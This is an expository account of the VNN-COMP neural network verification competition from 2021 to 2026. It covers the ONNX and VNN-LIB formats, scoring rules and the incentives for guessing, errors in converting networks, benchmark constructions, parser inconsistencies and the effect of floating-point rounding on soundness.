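In the first VNN-COMP, each team rewrote the properties for its own tool and ran the tool on its own computers. Bak, Liu and Johnson (2021) report in *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)* that every team received the networks as ONNX files and the properties as VNN-LIB files. The organisers, instead of the teams, ran all twelve tools on machines rented from Amazon Web Services (AWS). VNN-COMP has kept this arrangement since.

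### The network as an ONNX file

ONNX (Open Neural Network Exchange) is an open format for trained models. Frameworks such as PyTorch and TensorFlow each store networks in their own way, and ONNX lets people train a network in one framework and run it in another. Verification researchers could therefore adopt a format that machine learning developers already used.

An ONNX file is binary, so people can't read it directly. Written out as text, the file for the example network f(x0, x1) = ReLU(x0 − x1) would contain roughly this:

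```
opset    13
input    X: float32, shape [1, 2]
weights  W: float32, shape [2, 1], values 1 and -1
node     S = MatMul(X, W)
node     Y = Relu(S)
output   Y: float32, shape [1, 1]
```

X, W, S and Y are tensors, which are arrays of numbers with any number of dimensions. The shape gives the size in each dimension, so X has one row and two columns. MatMul multiplies the row (x0, x1) by the column (1, −1), which gives x0 − x1, and Relu then computes the output. Several nodes can use the output of one earlier node, so the nodes form a graph, and a file can describe the layer-skipping connections of a residual network.

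MatMul and Relu belong to ONNX's set of operators, the opset. ONNX's developers sometimes change what an operator does, so each file contains the version number of the opset it uses. Softmax, which turns scores into positive numbers that add up to 1, changed in opset 13. With default settings and an input tensor of shape [1, 2, 3], all six outputs add up to 1 in opset 12, while each group of three adds up to 1 in opset 13.

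A float32 weight takes four bytes, so an ONNX file is much smaller than an SMT-LIB script for the same network. The largest network in the 2022 competition had about 138 million parameters, or 550 megabytes at this precision. ONNX wastes space when most weights are zero. Bak and colleagues mention database-lookup networks whose files had to store every zero. The largest of these files took 336.5 megabytes each, but only 790 kilobytes after compression.

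### The query as a VNN-LIB file

A VNN-LIB 1.0 file contains the constraints on the inputs and outputs. The following file encodes the question of whether the example network's output can reach 0.4. Its layout follows an example in *TorchVNNLIB*, an article about loading such files quickly.

```
; Can the output reach 0.4?
(declare-const X_0 Real)
(declare-const X_1 Real)
(declare-const Y_0 Real)

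(assert (>= X_0 0.0))
(assert (<= X_0 0.5))
(assert (>= X_1 0.0))
(assert (<= X_1 1.0))

(assert (>= Y_0 0.4))
```

The line with the semicolon is a comment. The next three lines declare the unknowns as real numbers. X_0 and X_1 stand for the network's inputs and Y_0 for its output, and verifiers tell inputs from outputs by the first letter. The next four lines bound the inputs, and the last line describes the violation. The answer is sat, as before, and would be unsat if the last line used 0.8.

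Files for images are much longer. A colour image from the CIFAR-10 collection has 32 rows, 32 columns and three colour values per pixel, so its file needs 3,072 input declarations and 6,144 bounds.

Each variable in such a file usually has a single number, so the writer and the verifier must agree on the order in which the tensor's elements are numbered. The usual order is row-major, in which the last index changes fastest. If all indices start at 0, colour c at row r and column k becomes number 1,024c + 32r + k, and the green value (c = 1) at row 2 and column 5 is X_1093. Demarchi and colleagues also name row-major order in their 2023 paper on VNN-LIB, but the formula they print makes the first index change fastest. Under that formula, the same value would be X_487, which in row-major order is the red value at row 15 and column 7. They recommend the notation X_1-2-5, which avoids the calculation.

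Robustness needs an "or", because a classifier can fail in several ways. Suppose a classifier with two inputs and three classes assigns the input (0.6, 0.3) to class 0, and this should not change if each input moves by up to 0.1. The bounds are then 0.5 to 0.7 for X_0 and 0.2 to 0.4 for X_1, and the violation is:

```
(assert (or
    (and (>= Y_1 Y_0))
    (and (>= Y_2 Y_0))
))
```

The property fails if class 1 or class 2 ties with or outscores class 0. The general form of VNN-COMP's queries is an "or" over cases, each of which is an "and" over simple constraints. Here each "and" contains only one comparison, so it has no effect.

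The "and" matters for one of the properties of the ACAS Xu collision avoidance networks, which forbids strong turns in certain situations. These networks recommend the advice with the lowest score. If Y_3 is the score for "strong left" and Y_4 for "strong right", the violation is:

```
(assert (or
    (and (<= Y_3 Y_0) (<= Y_3 Y_1) (<= Y_3 Y_2))
    (and (<= Y_4 Y_0) (<= Y_4 Y_1) (<= Y_4 Y_2))
))
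```

Y_3 and Y_4 need no comparison with each other, since either strong turn is a violation.

The cases can also contain input constraints. In the database benchmark, each range of inputs has its own range of permitted outputs. If inputs from 100 to 200 must give outputs from 40 to 60, one case combines that input range with an output below 40, and another combines it with an output above 60. A verifier can treat each case as a separate query.

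### What the query file leaves out

These files look like SMT-LIB scripts, and Ladner and colleagues describe VNN-LIB 1.0 as a subset of SMT-LIB. The main difference is that the network is in a separate file. Nothing in the query connects Y_0 to X_0 and X_1, so an SMT solver would treat Y_0 as independent of them. Given the version with 0.8, it would answer sat, for example with X_0 = 0, X_1 = 0 and Y_0 = 0.8. A verifier answers unsat because it also reads the ONNX file, which rules out this combination.

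Because the network is separate from the query, several networks can share one query. The ACAS Xu benchmark applies four properties to all 45 networks and six properties to one network each, which makes 186 instances. If these were SMT-LIB scripts, each would need to include a copy of its network.

The separation also has drawbacks. The meaning of a query depends on ONNX's informal semantics, and a VNN-LIB 1.0 query can refer only to the network's inputs and outputs. It therefore can't include a helper variable like s, which the SMT-LIB script for the example network used for the sum inside the node.

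### The 2023 paper and CoCoNet

VNN-COMP had already used VNN-LIB twice when Demarchi and colleagues published their paper. Developers could follow an example parser (a program that reads the files) by Stanley Bak, a competition organiser. David Shriver later wrote a fuller parser, *vnnlib*, which is meant to read everything Bak's could and return the result in the same form, though it was slower on some large files.

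Reading VNN-LIB files correctly was not trivial. According to VNN-COMP's *vnncomp2021 results*, the organisers removed one tool's results on a handwritten-digit benchmark after the contest because the tool had a bug in its VNN-LIB parsing. As with DRAT proofs in SAT, a widely used program served partly as the specification.

Demarchi and colleagues based their list of permitted ONNX operators on networks from VNN-COMP and a public collection of models. They left out residual networks, although VNN-COMP had already included a benchmark of these in 2021. The developers of the verifier α,β-CROWN had proposed that benchmark to encourage more general tools.

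The paper and the competition also differ on what the output constraints describe. The paper's example is a cruise control network that takes the car's speed, the relative speed of the car ahead and the distance between them, and outputs an acceleration. Demarchi and colleagues use the constraint to describe the safe zone, −3 ≤ y0 ≤ 1. VNN-COMP's files describe the violation, so the constraint would have to be y0 < −3 or y0 > 1.

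The paper also presents CoCoNet, a graphical program for people who want to verify a network without learning VNN-LIB. The user builds a network from blocks, one for each layer, and CoCoNet computes each layer's output size. It can export the network to PyTorch for training and read it back. The user then attaches a property, by filling in bounds or typing SMT-LIB constraints, and saves everything as ONNX and VNN-LIB files. Demarchi and colleagues hoped that developers of verifiers would only have to support one format. They also wanted CoCoNet to display networks from TensorFlow, Keras and .nnet files, but they describe importing only from ONNX and PyTorch.

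### From benchmark proposals to results

The 2025 competition took about five and a half months. According to VNN-COMP's website, registration opened on 8 February and a meeting about the rules followed on 3 April. Initial benchmark proposals were due on 8 May, the teams voted on them in June, and tools were due on 14 July. The organisers presented the results in Zagreb on 22 July.

Each benchmark includes a list of its instances. An entry in the list names a network file, a query file and a time limit in seconds, for example:

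```
ACASXU_run2a_4_2_batch_2000.onnx,prop_2.vnnlib,116
```

A benchmark's proposer sets the time limit for each instance, but the limits can't total more than six hours. The 116-second limit comes from this cap, since 186 instances at 116 seconds each total 24 seconds less than six hours. The SAT competition's Main track and SMT-COMP's Single Query Track each have one limit for all instances. VNN-COMP's rule lets a proposer choose between a few hard instances and many easier ones, but it excludes any instance that needs more than six hours.

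In 2021 each team could propose one benchmark. From 2022 a team could submit or endorse two, so a company could contribute a problem without entering a tool. Proposers also had to provide a way to draw new random instances for the final run, such as other images for the same classifier. This keeps teams from storing the answers. They may still tune their tools to each benchmark, and many choose different methods and settings for different networks, though NeuralSAT's developers say their tool needs no tuning. SAT solvers, by contrast, face new formulas from sources their developers may never have seen, so VNN-COMP's results are a weaker guide to how a tool would do on an unfamiliar problem.

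Since 2024 the tool teams have voted on which benchmarks to score. A benchmark enters the regular track if at least half of the teams vote for it, and the extended track if it gets at least one vote. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) lists 16 regular and 9 extended benchmarks. The teams have a reason to prefer benchmarks that suit their own tools, though the threshold of one half prevents a single team from putting its favourite into the regular track. In the SAT and SMT competitions, the organisers select the instances, largely at random.

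*Verification Benchmarks and Evaluation*, an online guide, describes the three scripts each team supplies. The first installs the tool, the second prepares it for an instance, and the third runs it with the network, the query and the time limit. In 2021 the organisers started the installation scripts by hand and often had to work with the teams to fix problems. In 2022 they built a website where a team could enter the location of its code and start a test on a cloud machine. VNN-COMP later published the program behind the website, with a note that the process had been "a bit convoluted and sometimes hectic".

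Teams can choose the machine their tool runs on. Since 2023 the reports have listed three:

| Processors | Memory (gigabytes) | Graphics processor |
|---|---|---|
| 64 | 256 | none |
| 32 | 128 | A10G, 24 gigabytes |
| 8 | 61 | V100, 16 gigabytes |

In 2022 each of these machines cost about three dollars an hour. SAT organisers run all solvers in a track on the same hardware, but that would be unfair here because some verifiers need a graphics processor and others benefit from many ordinary processors. Equal cost is a reasonable substitute for identical hardware, though it makes the ranking depend partly on Amazon's prices. In 2025 the two best tools used the machine with the A10G, and the third, PyRAT, used the one without a graphics processor.

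The machines are expensive. If all seven ranked tools in 2025 had used the full six hours on all 25 benchmarks, they would have needed 1,050 hours of machine time, which would have cost about 3,000 dollars at the 2022 price, not counting the tests beforehand. In 2026 the organisers published their evaluation platform so that teams could run these tests on their own servers. Ladner and colleagues hope the platform will also make it easier to stop using AWS.

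A tool that answers sat must supply a counterexample file, in a format introduced in 2022. For the example query, it could look like this:

```
sat
((X_0 0.5)
(X_1 0.0)
(Y_0 0.5))
```

This corresponds to the "v" line in a SAT solver's output. The organisers run the network on X_0 and X_1 in ONNX Runtime and check whether the inputs and the computed output satisfy the query. From 2023 they ignored the output values in the file, because some tools left them out or gave values that differed from ONNX Runtime's. Rounding errors complicate the check when a counterexample is very close to the boundary. An unsat answer needs no evidence, whereas the SAT competition requires a proof.

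### Points, and when guessing pays

A right answer earns 10 points, whether it is sat or unsat. A wrong answer costs 150 points, and a time-out, crash or "unknown" counts as 0. For each benchmark, the organisers divide a tool's points by those of the best tool and multiply by 100. The final score is the sum over the benchmarks. Here is an invented contest with two tools and no wrong answers:

| Tool | Benchmark A, 100 instances | Benchmark B, 25 instances | Final score |
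|---|---|---|---|
| P | 80 solved, 800 points, score 80 | 20 solved, 200 points, score 100 | 180 |
| Q | 100 solved, 1,000 points, score 100 | 12 solved, 120 points, score 60 | 160 |

P wins even though it solved fewer instances than Q (100 against 112), because the scaling gives both benchmarks the same weight and an instance in the smaller one therefore counts for more. SMT-COMP adjusts for size less drastically, so a large family of instances still counts for more than a small one there.

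The scaling also makes the effect of a mistake depend on the benchmark. If P gives one additional, wrong answer in benchmark A, it drops to 650 points and a score of 65, but still wins with 165 in total. If the wrong answer is in benchmark B, P drops to 50 points and Q becomes the best tool there with 120. P's score in B is then about 42 and Q's is 100, so Q wins by 200 to about 122.

The penalty is meant to make a tool answer only when it is sure. Suppose a tool has run out of ideas and could guess, with probability p of being right. On average the guess is worth

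10p − 150(1 − p) = 160p − 150

points. This is positive only if p is greater than 150/160, or 93.75 percent. In other words, one wrong answer cancels fifteen right ones. In SMT-COMP's overall ranking, the corresponding threshold for entering a division is only two thirds. The SAT competition disqualifies a solver for a wrong answer, so a guess there puts the whole result at risk.

This calculation assumes that the organisers notice every wrong answer. A tool can't simply guess sat, because it has to provide a counterexample, but a false unsat goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample. If another tool finds one with probability q, guessing unsat earns 10 − 160(1 − p)q points on average. For q = 1 this is the same as before. For q = 1/2 a guess gains points on average when p is above 87.5 percent, and for q = 0 it always gains points. There is no evidence that any team guesses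 on purpose, but the same arithmetic applies to a developer deciding whether to use a faster method that makes occasional errors.

### How the rules changed

| Year | Right answer | Wrong answer | Time bonus | Guessing pays above | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 10, or 1 if easy | −100 | 2 or 1 | 90.9% | 8 scored, 1 unscored |
| 2022 | 10 | −100 | 2 or 1 | 90.9% | 12 scored, 1 unscored |
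| 2023 | 10 | −150 | none | 93.75% | 10 scored, 4 unscored |
| 2024 | 10 | −150 | none | 93.75% | 12 regular, 8 extended |
| 2025 | 10 | −150 | none | 93.75% | 16 regular, 9 extended |

(The percentages leave out the time bonus and assume that the organisers notice every error and that the instance is worth 10 points.)

In 2021 a counterexample earned only one point if random tests or a simple attack could also find one. This rule kept tools from earning many points for easy counterexamples, but the organisers dropped it in 2022. Even without the rule, attacks alone would not have earned a tool a high score. DNNF, which only searches for counterexamples, scored 24.3 in 2021, while the winner, α,β-CROWN, scored almost 780.

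The 2021 rules for conflicting answers were a bigger problem. Tools did not have to supply counterexamples, so if one tool answered sat and another unsat, the organisers had to decide which was wrong. They considered a majority vote and an "odd one out" rule, under which a tool was judged wrong only if it disagreed with all the others. If nine tools had missed a counterexample that a tenth found, both rules would have penalised the tenth. Bak and colleagues acknowledged this and suggested requiring counterexamples in future.

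The organisers introduced a new rule the following year. If tools disagree, sat is correct exactly when the tool that reported it provides a valid counterexample (Müller, Brix and colleagues, 2022, *The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)*). SAT organisers had already checked assignments in 2002. SMT-COMP, by contrast, removes an instance whose correct answer is unknown if two otherwise reliable solvers disagree about it.

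The time bonus gave two extra points to the fastest tool on an instance and one to the second fastest. On one ACAS Xu instance in 2021, nnenum proved the property in 6.4 seconds and received 12 points. Venus took 10.5 seconds and received 11. VeriNet, OVAL and α,β-CROWN took between 41 and 65 seconds and received 10 each.

To compute these times, the organisers subtracted each tool's start-up time, which they measured on trivial networks. nnenum had actually run for 7.4 seconds, one of which counted as start-up. This correction could affect the ranking. ERAN started faster without the graphics processor, and the original method subtracted this shorter start-up time from all of ERAN's run times. ERAN then scored 581.1 and OVAL 582.0. With separate start-up times for the two modes, ERAN scored 643.4 and OVAL 581.8. The organisers awarded third place to both tools.

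Brix, Bak and colleagues (2023) report in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* that the competition had dropped the time bonus and raised the penalty to 150 points. The organisers probably dropped the bonus partly because start-up times were hard to measure. Brix and colleagues had already called the measurement flawed in their review of the first three years. Since the bonus was dropped, a tool that takes 5 seconds on an ACAS Xu instance gets the same score as one that takes 115. The organisers still list speed among the things the contest compares, but it now affects the score only when a tool would otherwise miss the time limit. By contrast, every second worsens a SAT solver's PAR-2 score, and SMT-COMP has a separate ranking with a limit of 24 seconds.

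VNN-COMP added its two tracks last, as Brix, Bak and colleagues (2024) explain in *The 5th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)*. The tracks separate benchmarks by how many teams want them, whereas tracks in the SAT and SMT competitions mostly separate tasks or kinds of solver.

Each ranking adds up scores across its benchmarks, so a tool needs to support many of them to do well. In their review, Brix and colleagues considered this a useful incentive to build general tools, but worried that it might deter newcomers. The scoring also puts specialized tools at a disadvantage. FastBATLLNN, for example, has a very fast algorithm but can only verify networks with one particular structure. It could enter just one benchmark, which limited its total score to 100, and it came ninth of eleven in 2022 and last of seven in 2023. In SMT-COMP, a solver that supports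 a single logic can still win that logic's division.

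## The work of converting networks and properties, 2021 to 2025

Since 2021, every VNN-COMP tool has had to read ONNX networks and VNN-LIB queries, so nobody has to copy weights into each tool's own format any more. But a tool that supports both formats may still accept only some ONNX operators or some ways of writing a query. Before running any tool, someone also has to convert the trained model into an ONNX file that computes the same function, and write the property in VNN-LIB, which can refer only to the network's inputs and outputs.

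### Exporting a network

A PyTorch model is a program, so a converter usually runs it once on a sample input and records the operations. This is called tracing, and it can go wrong if the program contains a branch. Suppose someone writes the example network f(x0, x1) = ReLU(x0 − x1) as a program that returns x0 − x1 if x0 > x1 and 0 otherwise. With the sample input (0, 1), the converter records only the second case, and the exported network returns 0 everywhere. A verifier then returns unsat for the query y0 ≥ 0.4. That answer is correct for the exported file but wrong for the original program, which returns 0.5 at (0.5, 0).

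The converter also has to replace each recorded operation with ONNX operators. For example, PyTorch's max function can return both the largest value in each row and its position. ONNX has separate operators for the value and the position, so the converter writes two nodes.

In *Interoperability in Deep Learning*, Jajal, Kocinare and colleagues (2023) examined 200 bugs that developers had fixed in the main converters for PyTorch and TensorFlow. The converter crashed in 56 percent of the cases, and in 33 percent it produced a valid file that computes a different function from the original network. For verification, the second failure is worse than a crash, because the user may get a correct proof about the wrong network. About three quarters of the bugs were in the step that replaces operations with ONNX operators. These are shares of reported bugs, so they do not show how often a conversion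 fails.

Jajal and colleagues converted real models from Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and randomly generated ones. They then compared the models' outputs before and after conversion.

| Result | PyTorch, real | PyTorch, random | TensorFlow, real | TensorFlow, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversion failed | 20 | 2 | 65 | 800 |
| ONNX Runtime could not load the file | 27 | 741 | 19 | 757 |
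| Outputs differed | 11 | 100 | 9 | 220 |
| Outputs agreed | 1,361 | 881 | 1,212 | 43 |

(The table leaves out 798 attempts on real models that failed in Hugging Face's own software before they reached the converter.)

Of the real models in the table, 96 percent converted successfully from PyTorch and 93 percent from TensorFlow. The random models did much worse. Some of the differences in output may be harmless, since the test allowed a difference of only 10⁻⁷, which is slightly smaller than the spacing of float32 numbers between 1 and 2.

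The order of the operators explained the differences better than the choice of operators, which was almost the same in the correct and incorrect random models. Of the 320 random models with differing outputs, 312 contained a sequence of operators that never occurred in a correct model. The converters' own test models contained very few of these sequences. This matters for verification because researchers often attach unusual hand-made layers to a network before they export it, as the examples below show.

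Changes to ONNX itself seem to be a smaller problem for converters. The 18 opsets released by early 2023 added 149 operators and changed existing ones 217 times. Jajal and colleagues expected more bugs after large releases but found only a weak correlation (0.34). But they could not date the bugs precisely because many reports omitted the ONNX version. The result also doesn't apply to verifiers, whose developers have to work out how to compute bounds for each new or changed operator.

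### Reading the network into a verifier

DNNF, the tool that only searches for counterexamples, supported 25 operators in 2021, according to Bak and colleagues. Jajal and colleagues count 154 operators in ONNX. Most tools don't need all of them, but a tool can't process a network that contains even one operator it doesn't support.

Such gaps can take years to fill. The verifier nnenum could not analyse the large image classifier VGGNet16 until 2022, when its developers borrowed code from the translator DNNV to turn max-pooling into ReLU layers. VNN-COMP has included residual networks since 2021, but Ladner and colleagues list "some support for residual connections" among nnenum's new features for 2026.

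Some operators are difficult for verifiers because the size of their output depends on the input. If a network always selects the first ten values of a list, the verifier can compute ten pairs of bounds, but if the network calculates from its input how many values to select, the verifier has no fixed number of bounds to pass to the next layer. Agate, a new tool in 2026, could not handle such operators.

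Some normalisation layers are easier to convert than others. Batch normalisation uses a stored mean and standard deviation, so a tool can fold it into a neighbouring layer, as DNNV does. With a stored mean of 2 and standard deviation of 1, batch normalisation turns (1, 3) into (−1, 1) and (2, 6) into (0, 4). Layer normalisation, which is common in transformers, computes the mean and standard deviation from the current values, so it turns both (1, 3) and (2, 6) into (−1, 1). Fixed weights cannot reproduce this calculation, so a verifier needs a special method for it.

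Kaulen and colleagues report that the developers of α,β-CROWN avoided the problem in their vision transformer benchmark by replacing layer normalisation with batch normalisation and making the networks shallower and narrower. In 2021 the developers had also simplified their residual networks by leaving out batch normalisation and pooling.

### Axis order

The verifiers NNV and CORA are written in MATLAB, so their developers have to convert each ONNX network again. This conversion can put the array's dimensions in the wrong order, because ONNX's image operators take the colour channel before the row and column, whereas MATLAB and TensorFlow usually put it last.

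Take an image with two pixels, left and right, and two channels, red and green. Flattening it gives four inputs, in one of these orders:

| Order | X_0 | X_1 | X_2 | X_3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channel first | red, left | red, right | green, left | green, right |
| Channel last | red, left | green, left | red, right | green, right |

Suppose the network computes ReLU(red right − green left), and the query is whether the output can reach 0.8 when X_1 is in [0, 0.5] and X_2 is in [0, 1]. In channel-first order, X_1 is red right and X_2 is green left, so the output is at most 0.5 − 0 = 0.5 and the answer is unsat. In channel-last order, X_1 is green left and X_2 is red right, so the output can reach 1 − 0 = 1 and the answer is sat.

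Channel-first and channel-last order both work if everyone uses the same one. If the writer meant channel-first and the tool reads channel-last, the result is a false sat. The opposite mistake gives a false unsat, which is harder to notice. For robustness queries, a quick test is to run the network on the image at the centre of the input region, since the network will often misclassify it if the values are in the wrong order. Counting the inputs or checking the first and last values doesn't reveal the mistake, because both orders have four inputs with the same first and last values.

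### Properties built into the network

A VNN-LIB 1.0 query in the competition can compare outputs with each other and with fixed numbers. Ladner and colleagues list several features the format lacked, including support for linear arithmetic and for properties that involve several runs of a network. People who needed these features put part of the property into the ONNX file.

Ali Arjomandbigdeli and Stanley Bak did this for LinearizeNN, a benchmark based on a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway. They had approximated the controller with simple linear functions and wanted to prove that its output stays within a certain distance of those functions. The permitted range of outputs depends on the input, and VNN-LIB 1.0 cannot express that dependence, so they added a skip connection that copies the inputs to the end of the network and a linear layer that combines them with the output.

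The same construction works for the example network. Let x0 lie in [0, 0.5] and x1 in [0, 1], and suppose the output should stay within 0.3 of the linear function 0.5·x0. The new file would contain roughly this:

```
input    X: float32, shape [1, 2]
node     S = MatMul(X, W)      x0 - x1
node     Y = Relu(S)           the original output
node     L = MatMul(X, A)      0.5 * x0
node     D = Sub(Y, L)         the difference
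output   D: float32, shape [1, 1]
```

The query now needs only fixed numbers:

```
(assert (or
    (and (>= Y_0 0.3))
    (and (<= Y_0 -0.3))
))
```

The answer is unsat. The difference is largest at (0.5, 0), where it is 0.5 − 0.25 = 0.25, and smallest at (0.5, 1), where it is 0 − 0.25 = −0.25.

But Y_0 now stands for the difference rather than the network's output, and nothing in the query file shows this. The ONNX file has changed too. The deployed network returns Y and the verified one returns D, so somebody has to confirm that the first part of the new file matches the deployed network and that the added part is right. If the author had accidentally used 0.5·x1 instead of 0.5·x0, the answer would be sat, with a difference of −0.5 at (0, 1). VNN-COMP's check would accept this counterexample because it runs the same faulty file. VNN-LIB keeps networks in separate files so that verifiers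 can work on the deployed file, and adding to the network in this way loses that advantage.

LinearizeNN also differs from the deployed system in its inputs. The real controller receives camera images, but the benchmark's network starts with an image generator that takes the aircraft's position, its heading error and two numbers that vary the surroundings. A proof about the whole network therefore applies to the real aircraft only as far as the generated images resemble what the camera would show.

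Other benchmarks use similar constructions for different reasons:

- In ml4acopf, a network predicts how to run a power grid. The properties limit how far its predictions violate physical constraints, such as the balance of power at each point of the grid. Checking these takes sines and cosines, which VNN-LIB 1.0 does not have, so the benchmark's developers added the calculation to the network. The part that makes the predictions uses only matrix multiplication and ReLU, but a verifier needs to support trigonometric functions to analyse the file.
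- Carvana UNet, from the car maker Changan, contains networks that mark the pixels belonging to a car. Müller and colleagues describe the property that more than 1,314 of 1,457 pixels must remain correct. Written as an "or" over all ways to get 143 pixels wrong, the query would be impossibly long. The network therefore counts the correct pixels itself and returns the total.
- The Cifar Bias Field benchmark concerns smooth changes in brightness across an image. Its developers put a layer in front of the classifier that computes the changed image from 16 numbers. This layer depends on the image, so they had to make a separate network for each one.

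### Two copies of a network

Monotonicity is harder because checking it requires comparing two runs of the network. In the NN4Sys benchmark, some networks estimate how many entries a database query will return, and a larger input should give a larger output.

The usual workaround is to put two copies of the network into one file. To check that the example network never decreases as x0 grows, add a third input t between 0 and 1 and return

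d = ReLU(x0 + t − x1) − ReLU(x0 − x1)

The query is whether d can be −0.01 or less. It is unsat, because ReLU never decreases as its input grows. Using t instead of a second input x0′ with the condition x0′ ≥ x0 keeps all the input constraints as fixed ranges.

This doubles the number of ReLUs. If the original network has ten, the number of possible patterns of active and inactive nodes rises from 1,024 to 1,048,576. Simple bound propagation also works badly. With the same ranges for x0 and x1 as before, plain intervals put the first term between 0 and 1.5 and the second between 0 and 0.5, so the lower bound on d is only −0.5. The verifier must account for the fact that both copies share the same x0 and x1. VNN-LIB 2.0 later let a query refer to several networks, so the copies no longer have to be in one file.

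The aerospace company Collins proposed a weaker kind of monotonicity for its benchmark on the remaining life of aircraft parts, which compares other inputs only with one chosen point. The network's output at that point is a known number, so the proof needs only one copy of the network.

### Networks rebuilt for the tools

The constructions so far leave the original network intact inside a larger file. In other benchmarks, the developers changed the network itself.

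Two-level lattice networks combine many small linear functions by taking minimums and maximums. The natural way to compute them is along several parallel paths, but many tools accept only a single chain of fully connected layers. James Ferlez, who proposed the benchmark, therefore stacked the paths into such a chain and set the weights between different paths to zero. This preserves the function but makes the file larger. For example, if each of 64 paths has a 100 × 100 weight matrix in a layer, that layer has 640,000 weights in total. Stacking the paths produces a 6,400 × 6,400 matrix with about 41 million entries, of which 63 in 64 are zero. The largest networks in the benchmark have 67 million parameters but only two inputs.

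NN4Sys required more extensive changes. Some of its networks replace a database index, which finds the position of an entry. In the original design, a first-stage network chooses which second-stage network to use. Verifiers did not support this switch, so in 2021 the benchmark's developers merged all the networks into one with hand-made layers. The resulting ONNX files were large because they had to store every zero. A merged network may not match the original everywhere, because switching between networks usually makes the output jump at the boundary, and a ReLU network's output cannot jump.

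By 2025 the benchmark instead contained a single larger network that its developers had trained from scratch. This is simpler, but the new network computes a different function for a similar task, so proofs about it do not apply to the two-stage index.

LSNC-ReLU concerns the stability of a drone controlled by a neural network. The exact equations of motion contain trigonometric functions, so the α,β-CROWN team trained a small ReLU network to approximate them. A proof of stability holds for this approximate model, and extending it to the exact equations would require a bound on the approximation error.

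### Parsers

Query files were also a problem because VNN-LIB 1.0 had no well-defined syntax and no standard parser. According to Ladner and colleagues, each team therefore had to write its own parser, and the tools accepted subtly different files.

It is easy to see how this happens. The following lines all limit X_0 to at most 0.5:

```
(assert (<= X_0 0.5))
(assert (>= 0.5 X_0))
(assert (and (<= X_0 0.5) (>= X_0 -0.5)))
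```

A developer who has only seen files in the first style might write a parser that expects a variable followed by a number, and it would fail on the second line. The third line groups two bounds and contains a negative number. Standard SMT-LIB writes this number as (- 0.5), so a strict SMT-LIB parser may reject the line.

A parser that silently skips what it doesn't understand is more dangerous than one that reports an error. If it ignores one condition in an "and", the query becomes easier to satisfy, which can lead to a false sat. If it ignores one case in an "or", the verifier can miss the only possible violation and return a false unsat.

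Parser problems also limited which queries people could pose. The 2022 VGGNet16 benchmark was meant to test large networks, but its queries changed at most about 95,000 of the 150,528 input values. According to Müller and colleagues, queries that changed all of them caused a problem in the public parser. By 2025 the benchmark included such queries. Agate's parser still did not support strict inequalities in 2026.

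### How many benchmarks the tools entered

The competition reports give a rough idea of how much work all this was. They show how many benchmarks each tool took part in.

| Year | Benchmarks | Tools | Median per tool | Tools in every benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 9 | 12 | 5.5 | 3 |
| 2022 | 13 | 11 | 7 | 3 |
| 2023 | 14 | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| 2025, regular track | 16 | 7 | 15 | 2 |

(The figures for 2023 come from the teams' own descriptions in the report by Brix and colleagues, the others from the organisers' counts.)

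Until 2023 the typical tool took part in little more than half of the benchmarks, although every benchmark was in the standard formats. The formats therefore did not make every tool work on every problem, but the table does not show how much of the missing participation was due to conversion.

The number of benchmarks counted for a tool does not always match the number it could read. DNNF's developers said they had entered all nine benchmarks in 2021, but the organisers counted five, the number in which it solved at least one instance. In 2025 CORA's team listed nine benchmarks and the organisers counted 14. A tool can also stay out of a benchmark because its method doesn't suit the network. FastBATLLNN's method, for example, would have limited it to the lattice benchmark even with a better parser.

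The jump in 2025 is also hard to interpret. Developers had had several years to adapt to some of the benchmarks, but the teams had also chosen the regular track's benchmarks by vote, and they have little reason to vote for files their tools cannot read.

The table also leaves out teams that gave up before the contest. In their review of the first three years, Brix and colleagues report a large and growing gap between the number of tools that teams registered and the number they submitted. They suggest that many teams could not spare the effort needed to support the formats and such varied benchmarks. This is plausible, though teams also drop out for other reasons.

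### The case for simplified models

Simplified models are arguably acceptable for comparing verifiers. To find out which verifier is fastest or solves the most instances, the organisers need problems that many tools can read, and it doesn't matter much whether anyone deploys the exact network. Replacing the two-stage database index with one network allowed tools that could not have handled the original to compete. The benchmark's developers openly present it as an early step towards safe neural networks in computer systems. SAT users translate their problems too, since they have to convert a circuit into a list of clauses before a solver can work on it.

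This argument is convincing for ranking tools, but less so for claims about safety. A SAT encoding should have a solution exactly when the original problem has one. The stacked lattice networks and the LinearizeNN construction can meet this standard if they contain no mistakes. The retrained database index and the approximate drone cannot meet it, so an unsat answer for them applies to the benchmark, not to the system that inspired it.

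Simplification may also slow the tools' development, because developers have less reason to support features that every benchmark avoids. The history of ml4acopf suggests that harder files can help. In 2023, α,β-CROWN's developers extended its branch and bound method, which had worked only on ReLU networks, to general nonlinear functions. They named ml4acopf, which contains sines and cosines, as an example of what the tool could now verify.

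## Rounding errors, wrong answers and missing proofs, 2021 to 2026

Even when everyone converts the network and the property correctly, VNN-COMP's organisers still have to decide which answers are right. SAT organisers can check a "sat" answer easily, because true and false are exact values and every computer evaluates a clause the same way. They can check "unsat" answers using proofs in formats such as DRAT. In VNN-COMP, a counterexample may hold on one computer and fail on another, and an "unsat" answer comes with no proof.

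### Real numbers and machine numbers

VNN-LIB 1.0 declares its variables as real numbers, and most verifiers treat the network as a function on real numbers. But the computer that runs the network usually stores each number in 32 bits, or about seven significant digits, and rounds after every operation.

Rounding can make a program violate a property that holds over the real numbers. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (Manino, Farias and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of SoftSign, an activation function that returns x / (1 + |x|). Over the real numbers, its output always rises with x, but in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 at x = 15 to about 0.93749994 at x = 15.000003. A verifier that reasons over the real numbers can therefore prove that SoftSign never decreases, even though the program's output sometimes does.

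The result can also depend on the order of operations. In 64-bit arithmetic, 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001 if the computer adds from left to right, and 0.6 if it adds the last two numbers first. If a node computes this sum and the query is whether it can exceed 0.6, the input is a counterexample only on a machine that adds from left to right. Graphics processors divide long sums among many threads, so they often add in a different order from ordinary processors.

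The number format also affects the result. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) point out in *No Soundness in the Real World* that 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 0 in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit.

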